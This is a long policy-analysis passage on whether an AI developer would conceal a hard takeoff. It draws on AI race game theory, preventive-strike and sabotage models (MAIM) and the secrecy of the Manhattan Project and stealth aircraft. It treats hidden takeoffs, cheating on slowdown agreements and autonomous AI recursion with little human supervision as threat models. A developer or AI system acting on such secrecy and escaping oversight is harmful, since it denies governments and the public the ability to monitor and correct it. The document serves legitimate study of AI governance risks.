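The top row shows the exception the paper notes. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when teams don't much mind losing and differ little in capability. Complete ignorance is always safest because no team has reason to think it is behind, but a real company would have some idea of its own strength.

### When luck matters

The highest score doesn't always win a real race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but let the weaker side win by luck. Their players are two states building a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. If k stands for a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

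e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 in k wins about 55 percent of the time at m = 2, 65 percent at m = 6 and 88 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk of disaster unless the race is highly decisive. With a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when decisiveness (m) is below 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. But the two risks are almost identical when the race is perfectly decisive, as the middle row of the table shows for the same capability and enmity.

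The result changes at lower decisiveness because a larger role for luck restores caution faster in two states that know they are almost level than in a weak state that can't see its rival. The near-equal states cut safety because a slight performance advantage will decide the winner. When luck plays a larger part, that advantage matters much less, and both quickly restore their precautions. The weak state already worries that it is well behind, so a little more luck changes its calculation less. Openness also helps a state that is hopelessly far behind, since it can see that cutting safety would be futile.

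Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of the satellite Sputnik showed the opposite effect. Everyone could see that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Both cases are weak evidence for the theory because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. In the missile case, the Soviet Union was also hiding weakness rather than a breakthrough.

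People who fall behind in such games sometimes keep racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind took more risks. They were more careful when the risk to themselves was high, but competition still led many of them to choose the unsafe option. This fits the part of the model in which a laggard could still catch up. It casts some doubt on the idea that a developer would slow down once it learned how far ahead its rival was.

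A hard takeoff might be a highly decisive race, since a small head start could soon grow into a large one. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work and knew roughly how long it would take, and the United States was spending heavily on it. If AI follows this pattern, disclosure might be most dangerous near the end, provided the developers are close together, which would have to be measured.

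### Would the leader rather be seen?

Both models take what each side knows as given and calculate how it behaves, so no side chooses whether to keep a secret. But the leader's payoffs under different rules give some idea of what it would want.

In a perfectly decisive race with an enmity of 0.9, a leader with the maximum capability of 1.44 chooses a safety level of about 0.76 if each side knows only its own capability. It wins, so its position is worth 0.76. If both capabilities are public, the leader can win with full safety against a rival 0.9 or more behind, for a value of 1, but has to cut its safety to 0.5 against a rival only 0.45 behind. Secrecy is therefore better for the leader only if the gap is less than about 0.68.

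A leader of this kind would hide a narrow lead and reveal a wide one, much as people who fear a hidden takeoff expect. It would hide a narrow lead to avoid scaring a close rival into recklessness, which would force the leader to be reckless too, whereas the leader in Kim and Poggi's model wants its rival to waste time on research. Like the careful developer in Bostrom's example, such a leader could have an unselfish reason for secrecy.

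### Secrecy and agreements to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow AI progress so that safety research could catch up. The same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examined whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. Once the more capable firm's AI passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk doesn't fall as the AI moves further past it. If the firms can see each other's capabilities, they always race when the risk is low. At moderate risk, they may either race or both advance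 at the rate the threshold rises, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm's internal models stay hidden from its rival for a fixed period before deployment, so a firm can cheat on the arrangement and build a lead before the other notices. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and internal models stay hidden for six months, a firm that secretly races gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can respond. At low risk, the firms can't sustain cooperation even if the hidden period is short. At moderate risk, they can sustain it only if the period is shorter than some limit, and at high risk they can sustain it however long the period lasts.

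*Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines firms that would each stop if and only if the other did. When they can't monitor each other properly, their race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out, hoping the other will give way first.

In these newer models, information about a rival makes the race safer because it lets a firm punish cheating, which gives both firms less reason to cheat. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams have no agreement to protect. Each team makes one choice and uses information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Whether secrecy is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether the developers are trying to restrain themselves. Hiding a takeoff is a way of breaking an agreement to do so, but without that restraint, telling a close rival about the takeoff might only make both sides more reckless.

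A hidden takeoff would be more extreme than the secrecy Fudenberg and Koh analyze. They assume that internal AI models earn nothing and endanger nobody until the firm deploys them. During an intelligence explosion, a developer would use its hidden model to build the next one, so its secret lead could grow faster than the leads in their analysis. The model might also be dangerous inside the company, which would give a cautious developer some reason to slow down before anyone found out.

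### Where the models fit badly

Most of these models have two players, but the AI race has several companies and at least two powerful governments. Extra players make it more likely that someone else will independently make the same breakthrough, which shortens the time a secret lasts. They also increase the number of rivals that would change course if they learned of the breakthrough, which makes the secret more valuable while it lasts. Armstrong and colleagues, who allow any number of teams, found that extra teams always increase the danger when capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger if capabilities vary widely, because a weak team that takes large risks is then less likely to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry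 among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

Kim and Poggi, Armstrong and colleagues, and Emery-Xu and colleagues all assume a single finish line. But an AI developer can sell useful products before it reaches the finish line, if there is one, and coming second might still be very profitable. This lowers the stakes of the race, which makes hiding less attractive in Kim and Poggi's model. A long series of breakthroughs would also require the leader to keep one secret after another, and Kim and Poggi acknowledge that innovation often takes more than the two steps they allow. The assumption of a single finish line fits better if the first developer to start an intelligence explosion can shut everyone else out, but people who doubt decisive advantages dispute that.

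Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the losing state runs dangerous tests of its own, as a runner-up in AI surely would. Both sides then take fewer precautions, since each bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. If the leader hid its success, the runner-up would keep testing, believing it could still win.

The assumption about information may be the least realistic. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state either knows its rival's capability exactly or has only a general idea of the range, and it can't spy, leak, boast or bluff. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that states may choose what to share and may try to steal what they can't see. If strong developers could frighten rivals off by proving their strength, rivals might take silence as a sign of weakness, and a developer with a real breakthrough could exploit that by staying silent. Kim and Poggi let the leader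 choose whether to disclose a breakthrough, but its rival can only choose between two kinds of research. The rival can't hire the leader's staff, complain to a government or attack, as it could in models of preventive war.

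## Does fear of a first strike favour hiding or revealing?

Governments can attack the leader, unlike the rivals in most race models, and fear of sabotage is one reason to hide a takeoff. The possibility of hidden takeoffs might also frighten governments into attacking projects they can't see.

A state has an incentive to strike first when waiting would leave it worse off than attacking. It may expect an attack at any moment, or only expect its rival to become too strong to resist. An attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger is called a preventive strike.

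### Fear and brinkmanship

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined taking a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

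Suppose that two nuclear states each lose nothing from peace, 20 from striking first and 50 from being struck first. Each should strike if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 40 percent, since 0.4 × 50 = 20. If both put the chance at 30 percent, neither has reason to strike. If a false alarm then raises one state's estimate to 45 percent, that state has reason to strike, even though neither wants a war. If the other state learns of the alarm, it has reason to strike before the first one does.

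The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes a similar spiral between the United States and China in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Each government expects the other to attack any rival it thinks is close to superintelligence, so each is tempted to attack first.

Schelling's story fits a hidden takeoff less well. The householder and the burglar can each see that the other has a gun, and either can fire immediately. A developer in the third week of a takeoff may not have a weapon yet. It needs its rivals to do nothing for a few more weeks, and attacking them would make that less likely. The leader fears a strike, and the laggard fears what will happen if it doesn't strike. But the laggard is the one that mainly gains by attacking early, so the leader usually does better to hide.

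Schelling also explained brinkmanship, in which a state uses danger to get its way. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. It is easier to believe that a state will create some risk of a war nobody intended, for example by moving troops towards a disputed city. Both sides share the risk, and the side less willing to bear it backs down. Schelling pictured the brink as a slope on which a climber might slip, rather than a cliff edge where he can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

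A government could practise brinkmanship with AI, for example by announcing that unless its rivals agree to its terms, its AI systems will start designing their successors next month with little human supervision. If both sides think this carries a 5 percent chance of losing control of the AI, both are in danger until one gives way.

This works only if the rival sees the danger while it can still make concessions. A hidden takeoff might create the same 5 percent risk but would put no pressure on anybody. A developer that wants to bargain therefore has to reveal at least part of what it is doing.

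### Striking without proof

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modelled hidden weapons programmes in *Known Unknowns* (2014). Earlier theories of preventive war mostly treated shifts in power as outside states' control, as when one economy grows faster than another. Debs and Monteiro pointed out that large, rapid shifts usually come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make.

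If the rival can see the investment, it threatens to attack. The threat is believable when the rival would lose less from a war now than from letting the shift in power happen, so the state doesn't invest and nobody fights. If the rival can't see the investment, the state may attempt a fait accompli, revealing the new weapon only when it is too late for the rival to stop it. The rival knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence, even at a state that isn't arming. Debs and Monteiro illustrated their argument with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

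A hidden takeoff would be an attempt at a fait accompli. Suppose a builder gains 40 if its project stays undetected and loses 60 if a rival catches it and strikes. With a chance of detection d, a hidden project is worth

40(1 − d) − 60d = 40 − 100d.

If giving up the project is worth nothing to the builder, it hides a takeoff only when d, the chance of detection, is below 40 percent. At the invented leak rate of 5 percent a week used earlier, d reaches 40 percent after about ten weeks. This builder would start a hidden takeoff it expected to take eight weeks, but not one it expected to take twelve.

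The rival loses 15 by striking and 60 if a hidden project succeeds. If it thinks a hidden project exists with probability p, it loses 60p on average by doing nothing. It should therefore strike once p exceeds 25 percent, even without proof.

Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival never struck without proof, a builder facing a low chance of detection would always build. If the builder always built, the rival would always strike. The table gives the frequencies at which neither side would gain by changing its own behaviour. These frequencies are based on the assumptions that the rival always strikes when it detects a project, that it never has a false alarm, and that a state attacked while it isn't building loses 20.

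| Chance of detecting a hidden project | How often the builder starts one | How often the rival strikes after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 35% | 34% | 11% |
| Above 40% | Never | Never |

As detection improves, the rival strikes less often without proof. The builder at first starts slightly more projects, because a rival that has searched and found nothing is easier to reassure, but the builder starts none once the chance of detection passes 40 percent.

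The rival is willing to strike when there is only a 25 percent chance that the other state is building, so three-quarters of the strikes without proof hit a state that isn't building anything. If the rival lost 6 by striking instead of 15, it would strike at 10 percent, and nine-tenths of such strikes would hit a state that isn't building. Debs and Monteiro reached the same general conclusion that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to launch it against states that aren't arming.

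The builder would also be better off if it couldn't hide. With a 20 percent chance of detection, it loses about 7 on average whether it builds or not, because the rival often strikes on suspicion. If everyone could see that it wasn't building, it would lose nothing. A state might therefore welcome inspections before a takeoff but want to hide once one had begun.

That change of mind is a serious problem for a developer in an unplanned takeoff. If it could stop and prove that it had stopped, the 40 percent threshold would still apply. If rivals wouldn't believe it and would strike as soon as it announced the takeoff, it would be certain to lose 60 by announcing. Hiding would then be better unless detection were also certain.

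The builder's choice also depends on the size of the gain, and 40 is modest for something that might bring a decisive advantage. If success were worth 540 and getting caught still meant a loss of 60, the builder would hide whenever the chance of detection was below 90 percent.

### The threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using preventive strikes to keep the peace. They expect rivals to sabotage a state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and they hope that fear of this will deter such bids. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear state refrains from attacking because its victim would retaliate. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage a project before it succeeded, without waiting to be attacked.

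The sabotage could begin covertly, with spies finding out what a project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then spoil its training runs. If that failed, a rival could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually fire missiles at it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss this escalation ladder in advance so that each side knows what the other will tolerate. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.

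Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that rivals can already see and damage an AI project, because a frontier project needs billions of dollars of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could try to fix these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down.

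If they are right about visibility, MAIM corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where nobody builds and nobody strikes. But the threat of sabotage gives a builder more reason to hide its project than competition alone would, because rivals would sabotage whatever progress they could see. Arnold thinks a state under this threat would rationally combine secrecy with counterespionage and disinformation that understated its progress.

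Another objection to MAIM is that the punishment is too small. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the think tank RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival sabotage it, since either way it has no project. If that is all a builder stands to lose, it might as well try. In the worked example, the loss of 60 would then shrink to almost nothing, and the builder would hide unless detection was practically certain.

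Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still shape what the builder does. Rivals could reserve their harshest threats for the most dangerous methods, which would push the builder towards safer ones. Protecting the project against attack would use up money and staff. If the builder refused all demands for openness, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider stronger action. This argument is reasonable for a contest that lasts several years, but in an eight-week takeoff, rivals would have little time to warn the builder, wait for a response and escalate.

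Mild sabotage is also a problem because it would be easy to use against innocent projects and poor at deterring guilty ones. If a covert cyberattack lowered the rival's payoff by only 3, including the risk of retaliation, it would be worth launching even if the rival saw only a 5 percent chance that the builder was hiding a project. If the attack lowered the builder's payoff by only 10, the builder would keep hiding projects until the chance of detection reached 80 percent. Harsh sabotage would deter better, but a false accusation could start a war.

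### How much can rivals see?

Arnold's main objection to MAIM, published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits, is that governments can't observe each other's AI projects reliably. In his example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. American officials then order sabotage, and China retaliates. In his example of a missed signal, American spies fail to notice that a Chinese developer has started using a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

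He gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are incomplete measures of progress. New algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with its R1 model, which had cost much less than leading American models.
- Progress could come in sudden bursts, leaving too little time to gather intelligence, interpret it and act on it.
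- Many companies at many sites work on frontier AI, so there is a great deal to watch. Arnold thinks China has the easier job, because American companies are less secure and Chinese ones have close ties to their government.
- Spying is itself provocative. A spy who can find out how advanced a model is may also be able to steal it, and the victim can't be sure which he came for.

Even fairly good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has begun a hidden takeoff. A warning sign appears in 80 percent of real takeoffs and in 10 percent of cases without one. If the sign appears, the probability of a takeoff rises to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or about 30 percent. That exceeds the 25 percent threshold, so the government strikes, with about a 70 percent chance of being wrong. It also misses one in five real takeoffs.

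Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that any race to superintelligence would have this problem and that MAIM's inspections and agreed procedures would reduce it. They may well be right that Arnold is criticising the race more than the proposal. A developer deciding whether to hide a takeoff would still face the danger of such an attack, with or without MAIM.

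A related dispute concerns red lines, the activities that would trigger sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop progress. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does have a red line, which they call an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with full autonomy. They add that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. For example, American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no enemy has yet tested that threshold.

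But a rival might struggle to tell that a recursion had started, because a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one serving customers. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that a recursion might also be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and suggest that states could draw earlier red lines if those projections proved too optimistic. On their timing, rivals would have some room to respond to the longest hard takeoffs, which last a few months. To prevent shorter ones, MAIM would have to deter developers from activities well short of a takeoff, and a rival would be more likely to mistake ordinary research for a violation.

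### Would anyone really attack?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It starts from the assumptions that people use to justify racing, which are that the first state to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care most about survival. On those assumptions, a rival has strong reason to interfere. It may attack if it can't keep up by stealing the leader's work, and if it can, the leader gains little.

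Better security could therefore increase the danger. A developer that secured its model and methods while admitting that they existed would take away its rival's peaceful way to keep up. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly think that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Katzke and Futerman add that concentrating a project in a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

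Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the usual argument for racing them would not apply. Rivals might think their own chances of winning were good enough not to attack, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time for safety. Or the United States might mislead its rivals about its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably fail, because rivals could monitor the energy, buildings, supply chains and researchers involved, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. Arnold would be less confident, because he thinks the decisive progress could be in algorithms. If so, a rival might see the whole data centre and still misjudge what was happening inside.

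Katzke and Futerman recommend an agreement not to build superintelligence, and they describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their payoff table gives these values only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, each state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Inspections could therefore miss a good deal and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

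The conclusion depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they think a state that won the race might lose control of the AI, or lose its democracy to the few people who controlled it. If a government valued winning alone at 12, it would race even if it was certain that the other side was holding back. An agreement would then survive only if inspectors were likely to catch a hidden project. A government that believes it can control superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals might well choose 12, and that sort of government is the most likely to hide a takeoff.

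Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count provoking a war among the risks of a race but doubt that a preventive war is very likely at present. They argue that leaders have never encountered superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might fail to eliminate the other side's programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like harmless research.

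Nuclear weapons make a large difference to the worked example. Suppose an attack on the builder carries a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war in which the rival would lose 1,000. The rival would then lose 100 on average by attacking, more than the 60 at stake. It wouldn't attack even with conclusive proof, so the builder would have no need to hide from it.

Rendall and colleagues think leaders might nevertheless risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked it in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. If the expected loss rose from 60 to 500, an attack that brought the attacker a loss of 100 would be worthwhile at a probability of 20 percent. A nuclear-armed builder could therefore publicise steady improvements in its models without much fear of attack,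 but would have a strong reason to hide an explosion.

They also observe that the AI race has not yet produced the level of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race, and they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. This suggests that fear of attack has had only a limited effect on how openly the two countries work. It is weaker evidence of what the countries would do in a takeoff, when they would fear attack much more. The public record would also leave out any programme that had been successfully kept secret.

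### Companies in place of states

These theories are about states, which have armies and expect to survive for centuries. An AI company can't make war, but it can suffer a police raid, a hack or nationalisation, and its competitors can outspend it. The same calculations apply to some of these threats, with different numbers.

A company's own government risks far less by intervening than a foreign one does, because it needn't fear nuclear retaliation and can demand documents before it sends in the police. If a raid would do the government 3 units of harm and a hidden takeoff would do it 60, it should act once it thinks a hidden takeoff is 5 percent likely. A company that feared its government would therefore have to avoid even slight suspicion. But a government may also hope to benefit from a takeoff by one of its own companies, particularly if it is worried about a foreign rival. The possible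 loss would then be smaller, and it might prefer to supervise the project quietly.

Competing companies can respond without risking a war, so fear of them is more like the ordinary race incentives in the previous section than like fear of a first strike.

Foreign governments match the theory most closely, because an attack on an American company's data centre would be an attack on the United States. American nuclear weapons would protect the company without the company paying for them, and it would bear only part of the harm if deterrence failed. Suppose a project is worth 40 to the company's executives if it stays hidden, and detection leads to a foreign attack that does 60 in harm to the country, of which the executives feel only 15. They would hide the project at any chance of detection below about 73 percent. A government that valued the project equally but bore the whole loss would hide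 it only below 40 percent. Companies may therefore be more willing than states to risk secrecy.

That protection would be less reliable if the company also hid the takeoff from Washington. American officials couldn't defend the project, warn others not to attack it or offer inspections if they didn't know about it. This strengthens Kokotajlo's argument that a developer would tell the president. Debs and Monteiro's model also leaves out the case in which a state doesn't know whether it is arming. Washington could sincerely deny a takeoff that was under way at an American company, and Beijing would have no good way to tell an honest mistake from a lie.

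## What does the history of secret weapons programmes show?

Kokotajlo compares a secret AI takeoff to the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built an atomic bomb during the Second World War without telling the public, most of Congress or its Soviet ally. The project is a good test case because historians now know a great deal about who found out and when. But it was a wartime government programme, and an AI company would lack some of the powers the government used to keep it secret.

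### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved the American atomic bomb programme, later known as the Manhattan Project, in October 1941, and the Army took charge of it the next year. It cost about $2 billion and used roughly 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. At its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women at control panels kept needles within set limits. They learned only after the bombing of Hiroshima that they had been enriching uranium.

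The Army hid the Manhattan Project's money in vaguely named budget lines. By 1944 the sums had become too large to hide this way alone, so officials told a few congressional leaders, who got the spending passed without explaining it to their colleagues. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of war spending, had asked about one of the project's plants in 1943. The secretary of war asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

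Soviet intelligence found out much more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did. A source in London passed on British plans for a bomb in autumn 1941. The following spring, the physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and correctly concluded that the work had become secret. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, later gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kokotajlo expects a secret AI project to repeat this pattern.

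The United States hid a *working* bomb for only three weeks. Scientists first tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Army told local newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. On 24 July Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, who showed little interest because he already knew about it. On 6 August the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Truman announced that it had used an atomic bomb.

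Some Manhattan Project scientists wanted to reveal the atomic bomb before it was used on Japan by demonstrating it in an uninhabited place, but the government's scientific advisers doubted that this would make Japan surrender. After the United States used the bomb, it had good reason to explain the weapon, because Truman wanted Japan's leaders to expect more attacks. Six days after Hiroshima, the government published a technical history of the project, partly to inform the public and partly to show scientists what they could now discuss.

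Secrecy probably did little to put the United States ahead. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, because its experts thought the work would take too long to affect the war. Japan had no serious programme. If either had learned everything about the Manhattan Project in 1944, it would still have lacked the time and the factories to catch up. The Soviet Union might have caught up eventually, but the United States failed to keep the project secret from it.

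### Four years of monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The American advantage was public knowledge and looked enormous. What did the United States gain from it?

The bomb helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much it mattered compared with the Soviet declaration of war two days after Hiroshima. It may also have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can be sure Stalin would otherwise have ordered one. It didn't stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin that June.

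One reason is that the United States had very few bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. None of the 50 was ready to drop, and a team of 39 men needed about two days to assemble one. The government guarded these figures so closely that Truman didn't learn the size of the stockpile until April 1947. In May 1949 a military committee examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

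American leaders also didn't want to use the bomb to dominate the world. Some officers and intellectuals favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but Truman rejected the idea. In 1946 the United States instead proposed international control of atomic energy. The talks failed because the United States wanted inspections before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give them up first.

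The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design, and historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Stalin said nothing in public about the first Soviet atomic test. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on a paper filter, and chemists traced it to an atomic explosion. On 20 September the CIA issued an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

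The Soviet Union hid its bomb test from the public for 25 days and from American aircraft for five. But the aircraft could detect a bomb only after it had exploded, which was too late to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. A monitoring system that detected a hard takeoff only from its results would have the same weakness.

### When to show a secret weapon

The American monopoly had some influence because other countries knew about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but it hasn't yet told the world, so the machine can't deter the attack that sets it off. The real Soviet Union later built Perimetr, a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack, and kept quiet about it for some time (Mahnken 2020, *Selective Disclosure*).

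A government can't always solve this problem by announcing what it has. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) examines "clandestine capabilities", which lose much of their military value once an enemy knows about them. A new tank still works if the enemy has read about it, but a method of breaking into the enemy's computers may stop working as soon as they fix the flaw it depends on. If such a capability stays secret, the enemy underestimates the owner's strength and may risk a war, but revealing it may let the enemy find a defence. A vague boast might not help either, because the enemy may not believe it.

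Green and Long argue that a state may do better to reveal a secret military capability during a long peacetime rivalry, because it can influence what its rival builds for years. Revealing it in a crisis may achieve less, because the rival could back down, repair its weakness and return to the dispute two years later. In a major war, the state would simply use the capability. Many scholars had assumed that states would nearly always hide such capabilities.

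Two considerations affect the choice in peacetime. A state is more willing to reveal a capability if it has other ways to do the same job, and if the rival would struggle to counter it. These can be combined in a rough formula for the expected military loss from revealing a capability:

loss = p × W × u × r,

where p is the chance of war, W is what the capability would be worth in one, u is the share of that value that nothing else could replace, and r is the share that the enemy's countermeasures would remove. With an invented 10 percent chance of war and a wartime value of 100, the losses are:

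| | Other capabilities could mostly replace it (u = 0.2) | Little could replace it (u = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to counter (r = 0.2) | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy to counter (r = 0.9) | 1.8 | 8.1 |

If revealing the capability would bring a political gain of 3, the state should reveal it in every case except the bottom right. If the gain would be 1, the state should reveal the capability only in the top left case.

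*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives an example of each of these extremes. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The United States kept it secret because it would have been extremely useful in a war and the Soviet Union, once warned, could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. By contrast, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released recordings of Soviet air defence radio to show that Soviet leaders were lying about the incident. Releasing them was less risky because the United States had other ways to gather intelligence and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their procedures.

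Their longest case is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security podcast, Long explained that the United States guarded this ability closely in the 1960s. The ability gave unusually good warning of Soviet preparations for war, and American officials expected that Soviet engineers could fix the weakness once they understood it. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy officer, then revealed it to the Soviet Union, which built missiles with longer ranges and kept its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them.

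The United States took years to regain some of its lost ability. By the 1980s it was confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to make its submarines quiet, and admirals openly discussed American submarine hunting in Congress. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to convince the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

The change from secrecy to openness was less abrupt than this suggests. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official American statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines. But the Soviet Union could have known the US Navy's intentions without knowing how well it could carry them out.

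In an exchange with Green and Long, David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk that revealing a weapon might spread the technology (*Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). A rival that can't counter the weapon may be able to copy it, and so may other countries. A state might therefore regret revealing a weapon that still works perfectly. The formula above omits this drawback, which could be the largest one for AI. A company that reveals an AI able to do its research has less to fear from a countermeasure than from competitors trying to build the same thing.

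Learning that a technology is possible can save a rival years of doubt, but it helps less if the rival lacks the factories or skills to build it. In 1984, years after the United States had admitted to having stealth technology, the CIA expected no Soviet stealth aircraft until the 1990s. New Soviet weapons typically took about a decade to develop.

### How long stealth stayed secret

*Aviation Week* reported in June 1975 that the Pentagon was paying companies to design a stealth aircraft, one that is hard to detect on radar, so the Soviet Union could learn of the idea within about a year of the first studies. Mahnken follows two of the stealth aircraft that resulted, the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber.

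The US Air Force began the F-117 programme in November 1978. In August 1980, during an election campaign, the defence secretary announced that the United States had developed stealth technology, but he didn't reveal that the Air Force was building the F-117. He wanted to answer criticism of the government for cancelling a bomber, and the F-117 would soon need more money than the Pentagon could easily hide. The aircraft first flew in 1981 and entered service in October 1983. In 1986 a later defence secretary declined to use it against Libya because he didn't want to expose it. The Pentagon didn't acknowledge the aircraft until 10 November 1988.

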